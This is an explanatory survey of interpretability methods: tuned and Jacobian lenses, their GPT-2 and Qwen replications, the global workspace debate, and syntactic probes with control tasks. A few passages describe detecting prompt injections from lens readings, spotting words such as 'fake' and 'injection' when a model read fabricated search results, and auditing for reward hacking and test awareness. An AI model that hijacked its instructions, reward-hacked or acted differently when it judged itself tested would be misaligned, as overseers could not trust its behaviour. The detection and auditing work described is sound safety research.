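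Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in the invited responses published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He treats the tuned lens as a form of linear regression. If the model represents basketball at one layer, regression gives the best guess about what it will represent at the final layer, including related concepts that later layers may compute. A derivative gives the effect of representing basketball infinitesimally more strongly, which is too small a change to trigger that later computation.

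The Jacobian lens has another advantage, since it counts effects on later words as well as the next one. Nanda explains that when a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball straight away, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. He notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. Later words may therefore account for most of the Jacobian lens's measured lead over the logit lens, but they can't explain why the tuned lens came last, because the logit lens ignores them too. The training objective is the more likely cause. Gurnee and colleagues found that their template lens, which learns to distinguish contexts where the model is about to use a given word from other contexts, also sometimes showed the answer too early.

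### The case for the tuned lens

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) replies that the two lenses measure different things and complement each other. A trained lens estimates the model's eventual output, while the Jacobian lens estimates what a state represents when someone changes it slightly. As an estimate of the eventual output, "red" at 38% depth is a successful early prediction. In the France example, someone who knew only that "France" was present should give "Paris" a probability of 80%, and 5% would be a very poor estimate. The held-out loss, the low bias and the transfer to Vicuna all support the tuned lens as a measure of the eventual output.

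Some applications need only such a forecast, or less. Belrose and colleagues used how tuned-lens predictions change from layer to layer to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model. Their detector separated attacked prompts from normal ones perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and it mostly did better than a version based on the logit lens. But a baseline that used only the statistics of the middle layer's hidden states, without translating them into words, was perfect on the same five tasks, so the detector's success is little evidence about what the lens readings mean.

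The tuned lens's predictions at early layers can differ from the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues gave models several worked examples with wrong answers before asking a question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer, while the final output was no better than chance. An auditor might therefore learn from the tuned lens, but not from the output, whether a model could have answered correctly before the bad examples took effect.

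*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found something similar with sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process for which researchers can calculate the true next-symbol probabilities. The tuned lens's predictions at intermediate layers were closer to these probabilities than the language model's final output was. The paper suggests that later layers move the prediction away from the true probabilities, perhaps because they apply expectations the language model learned from ordinary text.

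It attributes the accurate prediction to the model rather than the lens, arguing that a lens trained on the model's output cannot learn more than the model has already computed. This holds for the model as a whole but not necessarily for the layer being read. In the France example, the lens also learns only from the model's output, yet it returns "Paris" before any layer has computed it.

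## The Jacobian lens and the dispute over its replication on GPT-2

The tuned lens estimates what a model will eventually output, so its readings can include information that a hidden state does not yet contain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens to read the hidden state's actual contents, and used it to argue that Claude models have something like a "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought. A self-described beginner then tested the lens on GPT-2 and reported that the logit lens outperformed it at nearly every layer. The code passed strict fidelity checks, so the dispute is mostly about what the lens should measure and whether these tests measured it.

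### An average over contexts

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Later layers carry the change forward, and attention spreads it to later positions. If $\delta$ is small enough, the final residual stream at a position $t'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

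The matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian, and it differs between texts and between positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text like that used in training:

$$J_\ell = E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The condition $t' \ge t$ means that effects on the current position and on all later ones count. To read a hidden state, the lens uses $J_\ell$ as the matrix in the general lens formula, with no added constant:

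$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Apart from the normalisation, a word's score is the dot product of the hidden state with that word's row of $W_U J_\ell$, so each word has one vector per layer. Researchers can use this vector to read a concept from the hidden state, or add it to the hidden state to write the concept into the model.

A Jacobian computed on a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and how that text uses the concept. Averaging over many texts is meant to keep only the general tendency. Gurnee and colleagues interpret a high score for "spider" as meaning that the model is poised to say "spider", now or later, if the occasion arises. This construct is a disposition, which a model can have without ever writing the word.

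They also make the stronger claim that the model uses the same representations for silent reasoning. They define the J-space as the set of states that can be built from a few word vectors, usually at most 25. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in hidden states. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From there until about 92% of the way through, the readings are words for abstract concepts, and after that they become predictions of the next token.

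### The results on GPT-2

The replication covered GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters). The code passed the identity check exactly and the finite-difference check with a maximum relative error of $8.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

The main test used 60 prompts held out from fitting the Jacobian lens. At each layer before the last, the test measured how highly each lens ranked GPT-2's top token. On the small model, the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43. The Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands at early layers and reached 5 to 38 only in the last two layers tested, so it did worse than the logit lens at all 11. On the medium model, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and nearly tied at the other, where the median ranks were 221 and 220.

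A second test used tokens further ahead, one to five positions after the one being read. On the small model, the logit lens led at every distance by 8 to 9 nats, a unit of log probability. A lead of 8 nats means it gave the token about 3,000 times the probability that the Jacobian lens did. On the medium model, the lead was 5.0 nats at the nearest position and about 7.2 from the third onwards. The replication's author concluded that the gap widens with scale, but at every distance it was smaller on the medium model than on the small one. Two models are also too few to establish a trend either way.

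### Common words and a false win

A lens can rank the right word highly without extracting anything from the text. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a learned constant, which the unembedding turns into a fixed amount added to each word's score. These amounts correlated 0.656 with the logarithm of word frequency, so both lenses tend to rank common words higher whatever the hidden state contains.

Subtracting the bonuses worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so word frequency does not explain the gap. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would put the right word at around 25,000. The much worse rank of 40,992 suggests that something in the reading systematically pushes the right words down, which a lack of information alone would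 not do.

Word frequency did produce a false win in another experiment. The author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ and set the rest to zero, after which the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top words were all fillers such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The remaining nonzero entries belonged to two coordinates that are known to take extreme values in GPT-2.

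The invented ranks below show how this can happen. One "lens" is a fixed list of words ordered by frequency, and the other responds to the text.

| Correct next token | Rank in the fixed list | Rank in the lens that reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| , | 1 | 30 |
| the | 2 | 45 |
| of | 4 | 38 |
| Paris | 2,500 | 3 |
| violin | 15,000 | 6 |
| Median | 4 | 30 |

The fixed list has the better median because most tokens in ordinary text are common. A researcher can guard against this by including such a list as a baseline, or by scoring each reading against the next token of a different text. A quicker check is to count how many different words ever rank first, as the author did here.

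### What the GPT-2 tests measured

The main GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper, in which the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token on Sonnet 4.5. The lens is not meant for that task. The result is a good reason not to use it to predict the next token, but it provides little evidence about dispositions.

The test on later tokens comes closer to the claimed construct, because the lens's average includes effects on later positions. But many tokens in ordinary text are commas, articles and word endings that a model settles on only when it reaches them. Log probabilities also penalise a lens whose scores are too extreme, even if its ranked list is informative. A fairer test would use words that depend on a concept already present, for example by checking whether the lens scores "basketball" above "tennis" after "Michael Jordan". Still, the choice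 of test may not fully explain why a lens that is supposed to register future words trails by a factor of thousands.

Another possible explanation is that the average was badly estimated. The finite-difference check cannot rule this out, because it tests only the individual derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues warn that individual Jacobians sometimes have such extreme values that the method of averaging matters. They tried using medians and excluding positions with unusually large hidden states, but neither made much difference on Sonnet 4.5.

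As described earlier, refitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little, whereas skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the median rank in the early layers about twentyfold. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that one entry of the Jacobian is 1 at most positions but 200 at the first position of every 128-token text. The average is then

$$\frac{127 \times 1 + 200}{128} \approx 2.55,$$

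whether there are 30 texts or 1,000, because each of them has a first position. Leaving that position out gives the typical value of 1. More data reduces random error, but it cannot remove a distortion that occurs in every text.

The rank was still improving at the largest skip the author tried, so a better-tuned lens might do better on GPT-2. It would have to improve a lot to match the logit lens. The best version had a median rank of about 400 at early layers, while the logit lens's median rank never exceeded 43. GPT-2 also leaves little room to improve on the logit lens, because it is one of the models on which the logit lens works best.

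The two fidelity checks would have caught many coding errors, so the author's inexperience is a smaller limitation than the size of the models. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they do not know whether small ones have an equally rich workspace, a less reliable one or none. If GPT-2 has none, a lens that finds nothing there is correct. The replication therefore cannot refute the claims about Claude, but it shows that the lens is not a drop-in replacement for the logit lens on every model.

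### Swapping concepts inside the model

Interventions test the construct more directly. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it detected. When they added the vector for "lightning" while the model read the user's message, the model did not mention lightning until the point in its reply where it named the thought. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials. A disposition to say a word when the occasion arises should produce this pattern.

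The claim about silent reasoning needs a different test, because the vectors were defined by their effect on what the model outputs. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the hidden state, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

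To make the exchange, they put the two word vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and find the coefficients $c = V^{\dagger} h$ that best reproduce the hidden state from them, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then swap the coefficients and keep everything else:

$$h' = h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c).$$

For example, let the vector for "spider" be $(1, 0, 0)$ and the one for "ant" $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The hidden state $(5.6, 0.8, 4)$ contains 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a remainder of $(0, 0, 4)$. Swapping the 5 and the 1 gives $(4, 4, 4)$. The third coordinate, which stands for everything else the model represents, stays at 4.

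On 50 two-step factual questions, such a swap made the answer that matched the new concept the model's top prediction 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might have worked only because the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before working out the answer.

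They also checked whether the Jacobian lens had picked out anything special. For each intermediate concept, such as China, they built a second representation without the lens, by averaging hidden states over different prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average for all concepts. They then split it into a part inside the J-space, with 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. These are the results on 90 questions:

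| Part swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 60% |
| Part of the second representation inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row means that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. This is stronger evidence than the spider example because the second representation does not depend on the lens and lies mostly outside the J-space.

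A reading can also be accurate when the model is not using what it shows for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language and swapped, for instance, "Spanish" for "French". The model then named French as the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in both kinds of task, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

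Ablation supported the same division on a wider range of tasks. The researchers removed the ten strongest word vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which is expected if the removed vectors carry intermediate results.

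Results were weaker when the researchers applied the same swap, such as France for China, to questions about capitals, languages and continents. They ran similar tests with months, animals and numbers. Overall, the swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that the vectors for number words do not match.

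### A mixed replication on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated several of these experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model about 75 times the size of GPT-2 medium. They fitted the lens on only 25 sequences of 128 tokens and skipped the first four positions, where the hidden states were unusually large. Because Qwen is weaker than Claude, they had to write new test questions.

The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words succeeded at both reading and swapping the intermediate concept. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported thinking of, and instructing it to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. This would be expected if swapping the intermediate concept works only because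 it brings in part of the answer.

Nanda nevertheless considers the core claims replicated. He suspects that the factual questions were too easy, since they used pairs such as France and Paris, which the model may represent as similar vectors. He also suspects that the poetry and arithmetic tests failed because of experimental mistakes or the model's limited ability. These explanations are plausible but untested, and similar explanations would also excuse the failure on GPT-2. The Qwen study differs in that some of its tests measured the claimed construct and succeeded.

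It also produced a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). These tokens ranked highly in the lens after ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse without context. Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls the results preliminary and notes that steering may just have disrupted the model. The results still illustrate how much a lens depends on its vocabulary, since English has no single token for this idea.

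### Four claims that need different evidence

Nanda separates four claims in the original paper. The evidence that would support one of them may have no bearing on another.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific: models keep intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space" | Swapping an unspoken step changes the answer to match | Such swaps work only by bringing in part of the answer |
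| Methodological: both lenses can read this space, and the Jacobian lens does it better | It recovers known intermediate steps more often, in several models | The logit lens recovers them as often |
| Pragmatic: the Jacobian lens is useful, for example in safety audits | Auditors find more real problems with it, at a known rate of false alarms | Reading the transcripts works as well |
| Philosophical: the space resembles the brain's global workspace | The model shows the workspace's known signatures, such as limited capacity | The representations share no common mechanism |

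The experiments on Claude support the scientific claim well, and GPT-2's next-token ranks have no bearing on it. Nanda found the multi-step arithmetic particularly convincing. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Patching experiments, which used vectors made without the lens, found the same steps at the same depths.

Results from other models bear indirectly on the methodological claim, because they show how the lenses compare on a different task. The comparison on Claude in the previous section favoured the Jacobian lens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) found hardly any difference on DeepSeek V3, a large open model. They asked it for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and put a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. With the logit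 lens, they could read the first number at the early dots, the second at later ones and, when the model answered correctly, the sum just before the answer. A Jacobian lens gave the same layer and position as the logit lens for each of the three values, and its accuracy was within two percentage points.

The agreement between the lenses supports the readings, but it is not fully independent evidence because the lenses share an unembedding and read the same hidden states. Brauer and colleagues had independent evidence that the dots matter. On a simpler task, they replaced what the model had stored at the dots with what it had stored there for another question, and the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11. Their comparison of the lenses, however, considered only number tokens, so it would not penalize a lens that raised every number by the same amount. It shows whether a lens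 ranks the right number above other numbers, but not whether that number would stand out in the full list of words.

On the pragmatic claim, Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. In one of the original case studies, a model received fabricated search results, and words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in the lens. Nanda says he would not have thought of prompt injection on first reading. He also expects many false positives and would like data on how common they are. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated auditing agent, the agent did moderately better than with sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into learned features. The agent did much worse at spotting two of the behaviours, language switching and reward hacking.

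He also warns about experiments that remove words such as "fake" from a model's hidden state while it writes a long answer. If the model then behaves worse, this may be because it no longer represents the situation as a test. But the edit may only have kept it from writing the word, and the word's absence may have changed the rest of the answer. Single-token answers such as "8" and "6" mostly avoid this problem because the model has written no earlier text that could influence them.

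### Whether it is a workspace

Nanda offers no firm opinion on the philosophical claim. Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that people become conscious of a piece of information when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of these processes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the J-space a landmark finding but see several gaps in the analogy.

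In the brain, ignition means that a faint stimulus either enters the workspace fully or fades away. The original draft had not shown this in a model, so Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped to one country or the other. Because they measured this without the lens, it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the lens's readings become meaningful. It does not show that different ideas compete to enter the workspace.

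The J-space also differs from human working memory in capacity, holding about 25 active word vectors, while people can usually hold three or four items. Many of the 25 are near-synonyms, and later analyses suggest about six separate ideas spread across the layers. The brain keeps its workspace active through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that successive layers, and the text the model generates and takes back as input, may partly make up for this.

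Butlin and colleagues, who study consciousness and moral status in AI systems, do not object to the term "workspace" but distinguish three things it could mean. The weakest is a privileged set of representations that the model can report and reason with, and they find strong support for it. The second is a privileged stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model, and they see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest is a workspace as the theory describes it, which also broadcasts to specialised modules. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

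The difference between a set and a stream matters because of how the lens selects its vectors. Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the network respond more broadly to J-space vectors than to other vectors, and interpreted this as broadcasting. But the lens selects directions that have large effects on later output, and Butlin and colleagues point out that such directions could be influential for different reasons, without belonging to one system. The lens's vocabulary also limits what it can show about capacity, because it would miss an idea such as "sheepdog" if the model has no single token for it.

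### Which directions survive the averaging

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out which directions the averaging favours. They found that in four open models, the average Jacobian did not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it.

Let $v$ be a direction in the hidden state and $K_{c,\tau}$ the Jacobian in context $c$ for a position $\tau$ tokens later. The strength of the lens's response to $v$ is exactly a product of three factors:

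$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect, $E_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|$. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much survives each stage of averaging:

$$\rho_\tau(v) = \frac{E_c\|E_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}{E_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|E_{c,\tau}K_{c,\tau}v\|}{E_c\|E_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}.$$

Lag coherence is high if the effect stays the same from one later position to the next, and context coherence is high if it stays the same across texts. The invented example below has two texts, each with two later positions, and represents each effect as a single number.

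| Effect of the direction | Text 1 | Text 2 | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Response of the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Changes with position | 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes with text | 4, 4 | −2, −2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The steady direction has the smallest average effect but the strongest response, because each of the other two partly cancels itself out. A document's topic stays steady, for example, while the part of speech changes from word to word.

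In the four open models, the directions the lens responded to most strongly scored higher than random ones on all three factors. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which they could vary one factor at a time. In nearly every run, the lens ranked the hidden variables in the predicted order. However, Ostrow and colleagues tested each open model with only one dataset and one layer, and the theory describes the matrix $J$ more directly than the vectors for individual words.

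They take no position on whether models have a workspace, but their theory affects how strongly some of the evidence supports one. They prove that a direction the averaging favours can account for any share of the variation in hidden states, so the J-space's share of at most 10% is weak evidence of limited capacity. The theory also offers an explanation for why the lens ranked "orange" first when Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. A concept that the model represents throughout a passage is likely to have the steady effects that averaging preserves.

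The theory may also partly explain why Gurnee and colleagues found that features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and other low-level bookkeeping. Their finding fits the idea of a workspace reserved for abstract thought, but syntax changes quickly from word to word, so averaging over later positions would tend to remove it from the lens even in a model with no workspace. The swap experiments are less open to this objection because they measure how swapping the vectors affects the model's answers.

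Ostrow and colleagues propose a variant of the lens that could help separate the two explanations. It weights each later position by a wave of a chosen frequency, so effects that alternate at that frequency add up instead of cancelling. If swapping this variant's vectors changed the answers to two-step questions as often as swapping the original vectors does, the boundary of the J-space would depend heavily on the choice of average. If it changed only local features such as word endings, the case for a separate space for reasoning would be stronger.

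## Probes for syntax and the control experiments that tested them

A lens outputs only words, so it cannot show how a model represents the grammatical links between them. To study those links, researchers train probes on sentences in which linguists have marked them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, reported that the hidden states of ELMo and BERT, two language models widely used at the time, contain entire parse trees. Other researchers then tested whether such probes measure the syntactic information in a model's hidden states, the probe's own ability to learn, or the meanings of the words.

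### Distances that match a parse tree

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, forming a tree. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The chef is out of food, so "chef" is one link from "was". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, through "to", "ran" and "chef".

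Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix $B$ that turns hidden states into vectors whose squared distances match these counts:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

They trained $B$ on annotated newspaper text to minimise

$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|,$$

where $d_T$ is the number of links between two words and $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$. The blog post prints this objective without the absolute-value bars. A programmer who coded that version literally could lower the loss forever by making $B$ larger, and the result would not be a structural probe.

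As an invented example, suppose hidden states have three coordinates, with "chef" at $(0, 0, 5)$, "was" at $(1, 0, -2)$ and "store" at $(0, 1.73, 4)$, and $B$ deletes the third coordinate.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance without $B$ | Squared distance with $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| chef, store | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| store, was | 4 | 40 | 4 |

Hewitt and Manning recover a tree by joining all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. With $B$, this attaches "was" to "chef" rather than to "store", where it would attach without $B$. Squared distances suit trees because they add up along a path, as the number of links does, if every link is perpendicular to the others.

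The table below gives the share of links that the probe placed correctly and the rank correlation between true and predicted distances.

| Source of the word vectors | Correct links | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (link each word to its neighbour) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
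| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The probe failed on vectors without context, so it had not learned to parse from word identity alone. It also needed little of the hidden state, since its parsing stopped improving once $B$ produced 64 or 128 coordinates, and BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024. Hewitt and Manning inferred that the models' vector geometry implicitly contains whole syntax trees. They limited this claim to a strict hypothesis about distances, and expected a deep network trained on the same hidden states to parse more accurately. The blog post adds that a probe cannot show whether a model has learned syntax, only whether the model encodes it in a form the probe can extract.

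### Random labels as a test of the probe

A large enough probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the hidden states are not organised around the property in question. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity with labels that have no linguistic meaning. For part-of-speech tagging, their procedure has four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
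2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Relabel the corpus so that a word carries its random tag wherever it occurs. "Run" might always be an adjective and "the" always a plural noun.
4. Train one probe on the real tags and an identical one on the random tags, using the same hidden states.

The selectivity of the probe is the difference between the two accuracies:

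$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

The random tags follow no rule, so a probe can only get them right by identifying each word from its hidden state and memorising that word's tag. These are the results on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
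| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, with a rank-10 weight matrix | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The five probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the results on the random tags show that the large multilayer probes could have reached much of that accuracy by memorising words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it lowered the two-layer probe's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the single hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

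Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), as other researchers had also found. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes use it as a clue, so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

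Hewitt and Liang ran a similar test on predicting which word each word depends on. In the random version, each word was randomly assigned to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%), while a simpler bilinear probe scored 82.4% on the random version and 89.0% on real grammar. They did not test the structural probe, but its failure on vectors without context suggests that it has little capacity to memorise.

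High selectivity rules out only one alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. A probe that predicts grammar from word meanings will do well on real labels and badly on random ones, so it will count as selective. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to mean that the hidden states encode the target property.

### Grammar without meaning

A probe might link "ate" to "pizza" because the two words often occur together, even if it has no information about the sentence's structure. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this clue from the test sentences of an English treebank. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had matching grammatical endings, chosen from a list of 1,361. "The chefs ran to the store" would become something like "The florps blicked to the drand", which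 has the same correct parse tree.

They trained probes on ordinary sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), then tested them on both versions of the test set. One was the structural probe, scored by the correlation of distances. The other, which they call the perceptron probe, learns the same kind of matrix but trains it to get the tree right, so they scored it by the share of correct links. A "majority" baseline ignores the words and returns the links most common in sentences of the same length, so nonsense words cannot affect its score. With the structural probe, BERT and RoBERTa lost much of their lead over it:

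| Model | Lead on ordinary sentences | Lead on nonsense sentences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking every word to its neighbour. With the perceptron probe, the three models lost 15.4 percentage points on average but all stayed above the baselines. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined word positions with fastText word vectors, which ignore context.

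This is good evidence that both probes had relied partly on meaning. How much syntax remains is less clear, because BERT's lead is narrow with one probe and wide with the other. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on sentences in which meaning and grammar go together, so their training did not require them to separate the two. A fairer test would also train them on nonsense, but there were too few invented words for that. These words were also new to the models, so the models' hidden states may have been worse in ways unrelated to grammar.

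The test also covers only a small part of the construct, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. A five-word sentence has 125 possible trees if links have no direction or label. With directions and 36 kinds of link, it has over a billion, and a probe is far less likely to do well by favouring common shapes.

### Decodable but not needed

Even a probe that isolated syntax perfectly would show only that syntax can be decoded. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a property can be decoded when it is useless for the model's task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

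In one of the recurrent networks, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense. Guessing would give 50%. The probe could not have achieved this by memorising words, because its training and test sentences used different verbs. Much of the information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained on general text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

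Ravichander and colleagues also trained a network on strings of letters, where the task depended only on the first letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though it was noise. They did not study transformers, but a counterexample in one kind of network is enough to refute the general inference that a task requires any feature a probe can find.

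### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT uses a property to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's last hidden states, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited states. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

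BERT learns by filling in masked words, and before any deletion it got 57 to 58% of them right. These are the results for masked words:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 78.3% | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 84.4% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
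| Named entity | 90.7% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Probes predict phrase starts about as accurately as coarse parts of speech. But removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 24 percentage points, while removing phrase-start information lowered it by less than one. When the words were not masked, removing phrase-boundary information slightly improved the predictions, and probe accuracy hardly correlated with the loss in prediction accuracy across the six properties. Six properties are few for estimating a correlation, but the contrast between parts of speech and phrase boundaries does not depend on that correlation.

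The experiment provides little evidence about dependency links, the property closest to what the structural probe measures. This version of BERT has 768 coordinates, so deleting 820 directions erased the hidden state whether or not the directions were random. With unmasked words, deleting 738 directions left 7.1% of predictions correct, compared with 12.3% when the deleted directions were random. Elazar and colleagues then gave the correct link types back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to only 73.8%, below the original 94.1%, so the deletion had removed other information too.

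A model may still use a property even if deleting it from the last layer has no effect. With masked words, deleting phrase boundaries did the most harm in layers 5 to 7. Deleting the coarse part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could predict it accurately only towards the end of the network. High probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to where BERT used the information. The deletion method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and probes sometimes recovered a deleted property from later layers.

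### How powerful a probe should be

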